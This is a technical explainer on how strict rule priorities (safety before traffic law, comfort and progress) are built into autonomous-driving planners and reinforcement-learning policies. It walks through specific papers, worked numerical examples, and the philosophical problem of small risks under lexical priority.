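Pass-or-fail scoring is central to an earlier method from Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. They rank trajectories by which rules they keep. With three rules there are eight ranks, from keeping all three, through keeping only the first two, down to keeping none. Their reward is higher for every better rank:

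$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right), \qquad a > 2.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, scaled to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. It is negative when the trajectory breaks the rule. The step function is 0 for a broken rule and 1 for a kept one. The second term, the average robustness of all the rules, breaks ties within a rank.

With three rules and the paper's value of $a = 2.01$, keeping the rules is worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, from highest priority to lowest. Keeping only the top rule therefore scores 2.07 points more than keeping only the other two. The tie-breaker, average robustness, can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, so it can never overturn the ranking. The general proof uses the same calculation with a geometric series. Because $a$ is greater than 2, each rule is worth at least $a$ points more than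 all the lower ones combined.

A gradient-based solver cannot use the step function, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a steep S-shaped curve, which the proof doesn't cover. With three rules and the steepness they give as an example, a trajectory that breaks the top rule by 0.01 loses only about 1.2 points compared with one that keeps it by 0.01, and it can gain about 4 points by keeping the second rule. Near a rule's boundary, the smooth reward can therefore favor a trajectory that breaks a higher rule to keep a lower one, which the exact reward rules out.

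Veer and colleagues' planner scores 7,776 rough trajectories in under 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor, then improves the best one with ten gradient steps. Planning took about 0.1 seconds on average in six simulated scenes, all run with the same settings. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner moved into the next lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. If its own car was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped. The researchers gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements, so these scenes test its choices without testing its ability to forecast traffic.

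This ranking differs from a lexicographic order of violation scores when the car cannot obey every rule. If every available trajectory collides, the reward is higher for one that obeys more of the lower-priority rules. A head-on crash inside the lane can therefore score higher than a glancing collision that involves crossing a solid line. How badly the car breaks the collision rule counts only in the tie-breaker, where it has the same weight as how far the car is from the speed limit.

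Benchmarks that grade planners often get a similar effect by multiplication. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, multiplies a planner's score by collision gates. One of the comparison planners in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind, modelled on that of the nuPlan benchmark. It multiplies a weighted combination of progress, comfort and speed-limit terms by gates for collisions and for leaving the road.

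If a gate is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, any trajectory that passes and scores above zero beats any that fails. Avoiding collisions then has strict priority, and the remaining aims can be traded freely against one another. But all failures score zero, so the score can't be used to choose the least bad crash.

The priority also disappears when a benchmark averages over many scenes. No amount of progress can make up for a crash within the same scene, but small gains in other scenes can. Suppose a bold planner scores 0.95 in 99 of 100 scenes and 0 in the other because it crashes, while a cautious planner scores 0.90 in all 100. The bold planner ranks higher, with an average of about 0.94.

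### Weights that fade during the search

Penlington and colleagues keep continuous scores and let the weights change while the solver is running. Their method, Lexicographic Descent, minimises

$$F_k(x) = v_1(x) + w_2(k)\,v_2(x) + \dots + w_n(k)\,v_n(x).$$

As the step number $k$ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, and the weights on lower-ranked rules shrink faster. For any two trajectories, the weighted sum agrees with the strict ranking once $k$ is large enough. The required $k$ is larger when the trajectories are nearly equal on an important rule, and Debreu's theorem implies that, in general, no single $k$ works for every pair.

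An engineer could give the lower rules tiny weights from the start, but the solver would then become numerically unstable and those rules would have almost no effect on the early search. Level-by-level planning also leaves the lower rules out while it optimises the top one, so it may settle on a solution that is a poor starting point for them. Lexicographic Descent keeps every rule in the weighted sum so that the lower ones can influence the search early on.

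Penlington and colleagues prove a fairly weak guarantee. If the scores are smooth and the set of possible controls is convex, the search converges to stationary points of the top rule, where no small change in the controls gives a first-order improvement. Such a point may be the best solution, but it may also be a local minimum that is much worse than the best solution. The theorem does not cover how well the result does on the lower rules. Penlington and colleagues note that level-by-level planning has the same guarantee.

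A toy problem shows how much the result depends on the speed of fading. It has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2. The top rule's score, $(x_2^2-1)^2$, is zero along two valleys, at $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, with a ridge between them. The lower rule's score is the squared distance from the point (1, 2), so the lexicographic optimum is (1, 1), in the upper valley. Penlington and colleagues ran the method from 10,000 random starting points.

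| Weight on the lower rule at step $k$ | Starts that reached the optimum |
|---|---|
| $1/1.1^k$ | 2.5% |
| $1/(1+0.1k)$ | 73.5% |
| $1/(k+1)^{1/4}$ | 100% |

With the fastest schedule, the search soon reaches a valley, but by then the lower rule's weight is too small to move it along to the best point. The weights in that schedule add up to only 10, which limits how far the lower rule can move the search. The sums for the other two schedules grow without limit, so the search always reaches the best point of some valley.

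Reaching the right valley takes longer. Once the weight falls below about 0.30, a search can also settle in the lower valley, at (1, −1), where the lower-priority rule scores 9 instead of 1. The middle schedule drops below that weight after 24 steps, before searches that start far down have crossed the ridge. The slowest schedule takes 121 steps, which was long enough for searches from every starting point to reach the right valley. Penlington and colleagues warn that a slow schedule may not find the optimum in other problems.

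They then tested the method on driving, with scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The rules, in order, covered collisions and clearance, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. Lexicographic Descent and a level-by-level planner had the same number of solver steps for each plan. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations on all five rules, but the level-by-level planner's higher averages come from a few bad scenes, including two in which it left the road and stopped.

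The difference was clearer in a scene the researchers designed to expose it. Another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The self-driving car can stop behind it and arrive late, or move into the free lane on the left. Arriving on time ranks above keeping to the lane, so changing lanes is the better choice under the ranking. Across 15 variants with slightly different starting positions and speeds, Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and the level-by-level planner in none. Lexicographic Descent's drive ranked higher in 13 of the 15.

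Its average violation of the collision rule was still far higher, at 0.0038 compared with 0.000056. The comparison treated differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties, so it can't have done much worse on collisions in any of the 13 drives where it was preferred. Most of the excess must come from the other two variants. In one, the car briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in forced the car onto the shoulder. The collision rule also covers clearance, so a higher score need not mean a crash. But a planner can win most comparisons under a safety-first ranking and still have the worse average on the safety rule, because a count of wins doesn't measure how bad the losses are.

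### Weights that are right for one moment

A weight is useful if it gives the right trajectory the best score in the planner's current problem, even if it ranks some other pairs of trajectories incorrectly. Debreu's theorem allows this. Suppose that, in a particular scene, each metre of missing clearance saves at most 10 seconds. If the penalty is the shortfall multiplied by a weight above 10 per metre, the penalty for any shortfall is larger than the time saved, so the best trajectory has no shortfall.

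*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test. Given a planning problem and its lexicographic solution, the test finds the weights for which a single weighted sum has the same solution and certifies them for that problem. The theory requires convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global optimum. Driving is not convex, because a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but cannot go through it, so the paper's planner solves a convex approximation around its current plan.

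Many planners square the shortfall, which makes the problem smoother but can leave a small shortfall at any finite weight. In the example above, if each metre of shortfall saves exactly 10 seconds, a squared penalty with weight $w$ gives a total of $wd^2 - 10d$ for a shortfall of $d$ metres. The minimum is at $d = 5/w$, so a weight of 100 leaves a shortfall of 5 cm and a weight of 1,000 leaves 5 mm. The shortfall never reaches zero because the square of a very small number is so small that the first few millimetres add almost nothing to the penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that whenever breaking a rule slightly would bring a real benefit, no finite weight on a squared penalty gives the exact answer.

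They also found that engineers' usual weights have the wrong proportions. Engineers typically set each tier's weight much higher than the next tier's, for example 1,000 for safety, 100 for traffic law and 10 for comfort. In recorded traffic from 14 kinds of scene, they obtained usable certificates for 11. In nine of those 11, the weights at the centre of the certified range were nearly equal, in ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. Even the lowest-ranked rule has to outweigh the planner's objectives of keeping up speed and following its path. In two kinds of scene from a separate set of tests, comfort needed a weight of at least 89, compared with the usual 10.

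No single weight worked at every sampled moment in any of the 14 kinds of scene. The researchers checked one episode every 0.1 seconds and obtained certificates at 83 moments. A certificate had typically lapsed by the next check, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The set of rules that limit the car's choices kept changing, and the valid weights changed with it.

Renewing the certificate each time would defeat its purpose, because the test needs the lexicographic solution that the weighted sum was meant to replace. Hajieghrary and colleagues tried a check that takes less computation, in which the planner switches to solving level by level when the set of tiers the car complies with changes. This check caught 55% of lapsed certificates. The planner solved level by level on 35% of steps and took a median of 6.1 seconds per step, compared with 10.9 for solving every level at every step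 and 1.1 for the weighted sum alone. All three are research prototypes and far too slow to drive a car.

Over whole drives, the planner with the low-compute check did better under the ranking than full level-by-level solving in nine of 11 scenes, a result the researchers call exploratory. Full solving may do worse because it follows the ranking exactly at each step, and the best plan for the next three seconds can leave the car badly placed for the three after that.

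The same team's tiered-slack controller takes the opposite approach and gives up exactness for speed. Hajieghrary and colleagues sort nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. At each time step, every tier has one "slack", a number for how far the car may exceed the limits in that tier. The controller squares the slacks and multiplies them by $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard. The team calls this a "priority bias", since a large enough benefit on a lower tier can still outweigh a small violation on a higher one. They chose squared penalties because the solver handled them more reliably.

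It is much closer to working in real time. The median solve took 28 milliseconds. With a limit on solver time, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 100-millisecond planning interval. About 12% of solves reached the limit and returned the best plan found by then.

The team tested the controller on 150 simulated Waymo scenes and compared it with a replay of the human driver. Across 16 safety and regulatory rules, the controller's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the human's, but it did worse on some rules near the top of the ranking. It kept off non-traversable surfaces 97.1% of the time, against almost 100% for the human. It also exceeded its road-edge limit, which is in the safety tier, on 4.9% of steps, but exceeded the speed limit, one tier lower, on only 1.6%. Large gaps between the weights therefore do not ensure that the controller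 breaks lower-ranked rules more often than higher-ranked ones.

When the team gave all four tiers an equal weight of $10^4$, compliance fell to 0.91 points below the human's. With an equal weight of $10^8$, it was 1.03 points below. This suggests that the differences between the weights help more than their size does. But the 95% confidence interval for the original 0.04-point deficit runs from 1.07 points below the human to 0.52 above, which includes both of the other results.

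## How is the ranking built into a policy that learns to drive?

A planner searches for a new trajectory at every step, using scoring formulas that engineers wrote. A learned policy does most of its computation in advance, during training. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in what the car senses and returns an action, such as a target speed. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. After each step it receives a number called a reward, which might be small and positive for progress or large and negative for a collision. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over the whole drive.

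Many of these methods learn action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then drives as well as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, because the software multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The standard method, Q-learning, moves each estimate towards

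$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the situation the car has reached.

The reward is normally a weighted sum of several aims, and a policy can learn very bad trade-offs from the weights. Suppose a car earns 10 points over a complete trip, in instalments as it advances, and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points and staying parked earns none, so training favours the crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for nine published driving rewards and found that seven scored the crash higher. Even the strictest of the nine allowed 2,000 times the crash rate that the paper roughly estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

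Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had chosen their rewards by adjusting a weighted sum by hand until the policy drove acceptably. Because an untrained policy crashes constantly, a realistic crash penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Rewards based on a rulebook

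The smallest change keeps a single reward but derives its weights from a ranking of rules. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this for a car that may cross a solid line to pass an obstacle blocking its lane, as German law allows. Normally, the penalties for colliding, leaving the lane and leaving the road all apply in full. When the car approaches the obstacle, the software multiplies the lane and road penalties by 0.1 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged.

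They trained policies on 800 such scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The largest improvement came from having the network choose a trajectory instead of direct steering and acceleration commands. The rulebook reward improved the results further, but it had no clear effect on policies that used direct commands. Most of the remaining failures happened because the car moved back into its lane too early. The simulator also signaled to the software when an obstacle was near, which a real car would have to detect itself.

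The result is still a weighted sum whose weights depend on the situation, so the rulebook influences what the policy learns but does not give safety strict priority.

### Filtering actions one aim at a time

Strict priority requires a separate value for each aim. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ for aim $i$, with safety as aim 1, and let $\tau_i$ be the tolerance for that aim. The policy starts with the set $A_0$ of all actions and filters it:

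$$A_i = \Big\{ a \in A_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau_i \Big\}.$$

This is the same filter that the RECTOR selector applies to its short list of trajectories, but the scores here are learned predictions about the rest of the drive.

In an invented example, a car approaches a junction and has four possible actions. The safety value is roughly the negative of the collision probability.

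| Action | Safety | Traffic rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | −0.01 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Slow gently | −0.02 | −0.04 | 5 |
| Keep speed | −0.04 | −0.06 | 8 |
| Accelerate | −0.30 | −0.05 | 9 |

With a tolerance of 0.05 on the first two aims, the safety cut-off is −0.06, which rules out accelerating. The best remaining value on traffic rules is −0.04, so the cut-off for rules is −0.09. That rules out hard braking, which would hold up traffic for no reason. Of the two actions left, the car keeps its speed because that makes more progress.

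The car has now accepted a 4% risk of collision when a 1% risk was available. If the safety tolerance is 0.02, only the two braking actions pass the first filter, and the car slows gently. With a tolerance of zero, it brakes hard.

### From fixed thresholds to tolerances

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 1998. They set a fixed threshold $\tau_i$ for each aim and treated all values above it as equally good. In effect, their method replaced each value $Q_i$ with $\min(\tau_i, Q_i)$ and learned these clipped values directly.

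Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to neural networks and found that clipping caused errors. The learning rule clips the value of the next step as well as the current one, so a small underestimate can put a safe action below the threshold. With a safety threshold of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, an underestimate of just over 0.005 is enough. They warn that the resulting policies "can be arbitrarily bad". Their version learns the unclipped values and applies a tolerance measured from the best available action, as in the formula above.

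One test used a simulated junction of a major and a minor road. The ranking put valid lane changes first, then safety, then traffic rules, and finally comfort and speed. Engineers wrote fixed rules for lane changes and for comfort and speed, while networks learned the safety and traffic-rule objectives. After 30 hours of training, a policy with a weighted sum of rewards collided in 32.9% of 1,000 random test drives, compared with 10.9% for the lexicographic policy. Changing the weights did not noticeably improve the weighted-sum policy.

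A third policy used the same ranking as the second, but it learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles and judged every action by the lowest of these values. Its collision rate was 3.6%, and this further improvement came from better estimates of danger. Li and Czarnecki also adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before testing.

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the thresholded method to streets with pedestrians in the CARLA simulator, using a separate learner for each objective.

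### How small concessions add up

A tolerance applies to each decision separately, so small losses of safety can add up over a drive. Suppose a car is approaching stopped traffic, and each tenth of a second of delay in braking adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a collision. The safety value of "keep going" is based on the best possible driving afterwards, which means braking hard at the next step, a tenth of a second later. Keeping going is therefore only 0.04 worse than braking now, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Progress ranks next, so the car keeps going. The same thing happens at each later step, and after ten steps the risk has risen by 40 percentage points, although no single choice exceeded the tolerance.

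Fixed thresholds have a related problem. Suppose a designer allows a total collision risk of 1% per trip. Whether the car can take a 0.5% risk at the next junction depends on how much risk it has already taken, but an ordinary action value depends only on the present situation. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the best value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equation does not hold for lexicographic problems with thresholds, so the usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy does not apply.

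They demonstrate one failure in a small maze. Reaching the goal ranks first and earns a reward only on arrival, and avoiding penalty tiles ranks second. There is a route to the goal that avoids the tiles, but the thresholded method cannot learn it. If later rewards are discounted, every action except the final step into the goal falls below the threshold, so the first aim alone decides each action and the policy ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, including those that delay arrival, so the policy never has to reach the goal. Earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues had found that the method also fails when the top aim collects rewards or penalties along the way, as a safety aim that penalises every near miss does.

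Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of learning action values. At each training step, their algorithm finds the most important aim that is still below its threshold and computes a change to the network that would improve it. It then adjusts that change to avoid harming any higher aim. They tested the algorithm on two mazes of kinds that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve. In one maze, 7 out of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time, and in the other, 4 out of 10 did. They did not test it on driving.

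Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a lexicographic method for urban driving. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their value. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the method applies its tolerance to the policy's action probabilities, not to the actions' estimated values. This presumably makes the tolerance easier to set, since probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

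### What Skalse and colleagues proved

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proved that filtering with a tolerance finds the lexicographically best policy if the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The tolerance must also be above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions.

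Taken literally, the last condition rules out ties, so the top aim would settle every choice and the lower aims would never matter. The proof also works if the condition covers only gaps between unequal values, which is probably the intended meaning. In either case, the tolerance is meant to absorb estimation errors. It is too small to let a designer trade a little safety for progress, and nobody can know its upper limit before training.

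For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. In the long run, the policy's loss on each of the top two aims is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

This limit is the tolerance multiplied by the effective number of steps, so it allows for the kind of accumulation in the braking example. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To limit the extra risk to one percentage point, the tolerance would have to be 0.0001.

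The result does not extend to the third aim or any below it. A looser tolerance on safety allows actions that a strict ranking would have excluded, and one of these may do well on the second aim but arbitrarily badly on the third. If a designer ranks pedestrians first, vehicles second and staying on the road third, the result does not guarantee anything about staying on the road.

They also developed a version that adjusts the policy directly, improving performance on each aim in turn while keeping performance on the higher-ranked aims near the levels already reached. This version has its own convergence proof, but for some variants the proof guarantees only the best policy among similar ones.

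Skalse and colleagues ran one experiment at a simulated junction with dense traffic, ranking collision avoidance above reaching the destination. With every method they tried, lexicographic or not, the car collided about as often as one choosing actions at random. The policies still learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers call this failing "gracefully", because the learner improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. On a road this would be dangerous, because a car that cannot learn to avoid crashes should not be learning to make progress.

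### One value for each aim, from cameras to action

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply the ranking to a network that drives from camera images and lidar. The network first condenses the sensor data into a shared description of the scene. Five separate output branches, called heads, then estimate the future reward for five aims, in this order:

1. **Safety:** avoiding collisions and staying on the road.
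2. **Risk:** keeping clear of other road users.
3. **Lane keeping.**
4. **Progress.**
5. **Comfort.**

Each action combines a target speed and a sideways position, which a conventional planner turns into a trajectory. Sharing the scene description across aims takes less computation than training a complete network for each one.

The heads predict a range of possible outcomes instead of a single value. For each action, a head estimates quantiles of the total future reward, such as the level that only the worst 10% of outcomes fall below. The software rescales these estimates and builds an ideal reference from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is minus its average distance from that ideal:

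$$\text{score}_i(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| Z_{i,k}(a) - \max_{a'} Z_{i,k}(a') \right|,$$

where $Z_{i,k}(a)$ is the rescaled estimate for aim $i$ at quantile $k$. One action beats another on an aim if its score is higher by more than a tolerance. An invented case with three quantiles shows the calculation.

| | Bad outcome | Typical outcome | Good outcome | Average | Distance from ideal |
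|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Go | −2.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| Ideal | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Going is slightly better than waiting in the typical and good cases but much worse in the bad case. Waiting wins by 0.43, well above a tolerance of 0.2.

That 0.43 is also the difference between the two averages, because the ideal is at least as high as every action at every quantile. An action's distance from the ideal is therefore the ideal's average minus the action's average, and the ideal cancels out when the software compares two actions. As written, the formula compares average outcomes in rescaled units, although Abouelazm and colleagues present the score as a comparison of whole distributions. A catastrophe that happens once in a thousand drives barely changes an average. Because of the rescaling, a tolerance of 0.2 also doesn't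 correspond to a fixed probability of a collision.

The policy then works down the ranking. At each aim, it starts with the actions that survived the aims above, compares only the pairs that are still undecided, and removes the losers. A lower aim therefore cannot reverse a result from a higher one. At least one action always survives. When every aim has its own rank, this leaves the same actions as the basic filter. Tracking which pairs are already decided matters when some aims are unranked, because a set may then inherit survivors from two aims at once. After the last aim, the policy picks at random from the remaining actions.

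The ranking also affects training. In ordinary Q-learning, the progress head would learn from the next action that makes the most progress, even pulling out in front of a lorry. The head would then overvalue situations that offer such actions, although the safety filter would always block them. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore restrict each head's training target to the actions that pass the filter for its aim. Li and Czarnecki had similarly limited each aim to the actions that the higher aims allowed.

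### A third of runs in dense traffic still ended in a crash

They tested the policies in CARLA at three junctions without traffic lights that had not appeared in training. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and evaluated every trained policy in three runs. The table gives the average share of drives that ended in a collision. The ranked policies used a tolerance of 0.2.

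| Policy | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, several heads | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| One head per aim, values averaged | 40.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| Ranking in training and when acting | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |
| Ranking only when acting | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% |

Both ranked policies collided less than the alternatives at every traffic level. Separate heads alone were not enough, since the policy that averaged their values did worst.

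Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version that also used the ranking in training because it completed more drives in medium and dense traffic. It also left the road less often, in 0.7% of dense-traffic drives against 1.3%. But the top aim covers both collisions and leaving the road, and the version that used the ranking only when acting had a slightly lower combined rate of the two at every traffic level. That makes it the stronger candidate under the researchers' own ranking. With only three trained policies per version, these small differences may be due to chance.

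Training with the ranking helped more when neither risk nor lane keeping was ranked above the other. In dense traffic, the policy trained this way crashed in 34.3% of drives, compared with 45.3% when the ranking was used only to choose actions.

The tolerance had a large effect. At 0.4 instead of 0.2, the policy trained with the ranking crashed in 51.2% of dense-traffic drives, about as often as the policies trained with weighted sums. The researchers did not report results below 0.2. They had introduced the tolerance because strictly comparing noisy estimates could stop the car from moving at all.

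Another policy compared actions by their worst predicted outcomes. With a tolerance of 0.4, it crashed in 73.8% of dense-traffic drives. One possible reason is that rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate, which makes comparisons based on them especially noisy.

So a policy that ranked safety first still crashed in about a third of its drives in dense traffic. Like a planner's violation scores, the network's values can be wrong. If entering the junction carries a 40% risk of collision and the network estimates 2%, the action passes the safety filter and the policy then chooses by progress. The safety head's training adds another error. Its target always assumes that the car will take the safest next action, because that action always passes the safety filter. Its estimates therefore describe a car that puts safety above everything from the next step on, while the real car keeps using its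 tolerance to make progress, as in the braking example.

### Learning from recorded drives

All these policies learn by crashing, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded drives, without letting it try anything new. The main danger is that the policy will choose actions that rarely appear in the recordings, for which its estimates are little more than guesses. LexiSafe therefore keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

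The basic version has one safety cost, such as the number of collisions, and trains one network in two stages. The network first learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to lower costs than usual in that situation. The weight is $e^{-\beta A^c}$, where $A^c$ is the action's expected cost minus the usual cost and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an expected cost one unit below usual gets a weight of about 2.7, and one with an expected cost one unit above usual gets 0.37. In the second stage, the network imitates actions that led to higher rewards, with a penalty for cost.

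The strength of that penalty, $\lambda$, changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \nu(\hat{C} - \kappa)\}.$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the estimated cost, $\kappa$ is a cost budget that the designer sets, and $\nu$ controls how fast the penalty adjusts. The penalty grows while the estimated cost is above the budget and shrinks when it is below. A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in order of priority, for example crashes before speeding, and gives each its own stage and budget.

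This priority is looser than a strict ranking, because once the policy is within its budget, only reward matters. In tests on 12 simulated robot tasks, LexiSafe and a rival method, LSPC-O, both stayed within budget on every task, but LSPC-O usually used less of its budget. On the five tasks from one collection, LexiSafe used 65% of its budget on average and LSPC-O 15%, with average rewards of 0.79 and 0.77. Yang and colleagues rate LexiSafe higher because it earned more reward while staying within budget, whereas a strict safety-first comparison would favour LSPC-O.

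Yang and colleagues also prove limits on how far the expected cost can exceed the budget. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so halving it takes four times as much data. To bring both the excess cost and the shortfall in reward below $\varepsilon$, the number of recorded steps must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{T^4}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\,L\,C,$$

where $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, $d$ is the number of parameters in the network, $L$ is its number of layers, and $C$ measures how poorly the recordings cover what the learned policy does. The full formula also includes the largest possible cost and reward per step, and having several safety costs increases the requirement further.

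The numbers quickly become impractical. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, $T$ is 200 and $T^4$ is 1.6 billion, before any allowance for accuracy or network size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks. The formula is more useful as a guide to what makes the problem harder. Poor coverage may be the most serious difficulty for driving, because the proof assumes that the recordings include everything the learned policy might do, often enough to estimate its cost. Recordings of careful drivers contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence about which actions cause crashes.

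The driving test used recorded data from MetaDrive, another simulator, with separate costs for crashes and speeding. Yang and colleagues trained the policy once with crashes ranked first and once with speeding first. In both cases, the top-ranked cost fell to its limit first during training, followed by the other cost, and then the reward rose while both costs stayed within their limits. A comparison method that subtracted a weighted sum of the costs from the reward did not reliably meet the limits, even when a crash counted 5,000 times as much as speeding.

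## Does strict priority make sense when every manoeuvre carries some risk?

Many of the planners described so far can put safety strictly first and still make progress, because they predict a single future for each road user. Every trajectory that keeps clear of those predictions has a safety violation of exactly zero, and the planner uses the lower-priority rules to choose among them. When a planner instead measures safety by the probability of a crash, exact ties are rare, because almost any two trajectories differ at least slightly in that probability.

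Suppose a car's top priority is to minimise the probability of a crash. The main road carries a crash risk of two in a hundred million, and a detour that takes an hour longer carries a risk of one in a hundred million. Under a strict ranking, the car takes the detour. If a hundred million cars did the same, they would prevent one crash on average and spend an extra hundred million hours on the road, which is more than 140 lifetimes of 80 years. The car would still take the detour if the difference in risk were one in a trillion and the delay were a week, because comfort and progress can't outweigh any difference in risk, however small.

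Staying parked can beat both routes. Someone may still run into a parked car, but that is probably less likely than a crash on the road, so a planner that is free to stay put would never set off. Requiring the car to arrive, as the early planner of Reyes Castro and colleagues did, gets it moving, but only as fast as the very safest trajectory allows. (Past some point, extra caution stops helping even with safety, because other drivers may run into a car that crawls or stops for no visible reason.)

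Hardly anyone wants transport on these terms. Societies accept some risk for mobility when they set speed limits above walking pace, and road authorities leave some dangerous junctions as they are because they prefer to spend the money elsewhere. A defender of strict priority who argued that societies are wrong to do this would be objecting to nearly all driving, by people as well as by software.

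### Three ways to handle a small risk

The same problem arises in moral theories in which some duties outweigh any amount of lesser good. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks how such a theory should treat an action that only risks violating the higher duty, and finds three possible answers.

Under zero risk tolerance, any chance of violating a safety duty rules a manoeuvre out, so the car stays parked. Under maximal risk tolerance, the duty applies only when a violation is certain, which is rare. The car would then protect a pedestrian only when it was sure to hit them. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold, above which the duty is absolute and below which a large enough benefit can justify the manoeuvre.

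Huemer objects to thresholds because two acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a car could make two overtaking manoeuvres on the same road, each with a risk of 0.8 in a million. Each is acceptable, whether or not the car makes the other. As a single plan, they carry a risk of about 1.6 in a million, which is over the limit, so whether the car may make both depends on how the planner divides the drive into decisions.

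Huemer also applies this to criminal trials. Suppose it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. Courts that demand absolute certainty can't convict anyone, and courts that accept less will, over many trials, almost certainly punish some innocent people. A fleet of cars raises the same problem. If each car makes 1,000 manoeuvres a day, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of a crash, a fleet of 100,000 cars can expect about 36 crashes a year. The company knows this in advance, even though every manoeuvre meets the risk limit.

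One response is to make the duty absolute only for intended harm, and to let people weigh harm that they foresee but don't intend. Huemer doubts that this works even for people, who can't be certain whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. In driving, the top rule would cover almost nothing, because almost all the harm in traffic is unintended. Lee-Stronach (2017), by contrast, argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if they are supplemented with more tools from decision theory.

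An engineer's practical reply to Huemer is to choose one unit, such as a trip or a year of fleet driving, set the risk limit for that unit, and work out how much of it each manoeuvre may use. This is better than leaving the unit implicit, because others can then criticise the choice. But the approach has a drawback in the mathematics of sequential decisions.

### Safety first as an axiom

Expected utility theory gives a precise account of what strict priority rejects. It deals with lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries fit a single expected-utility number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

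- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

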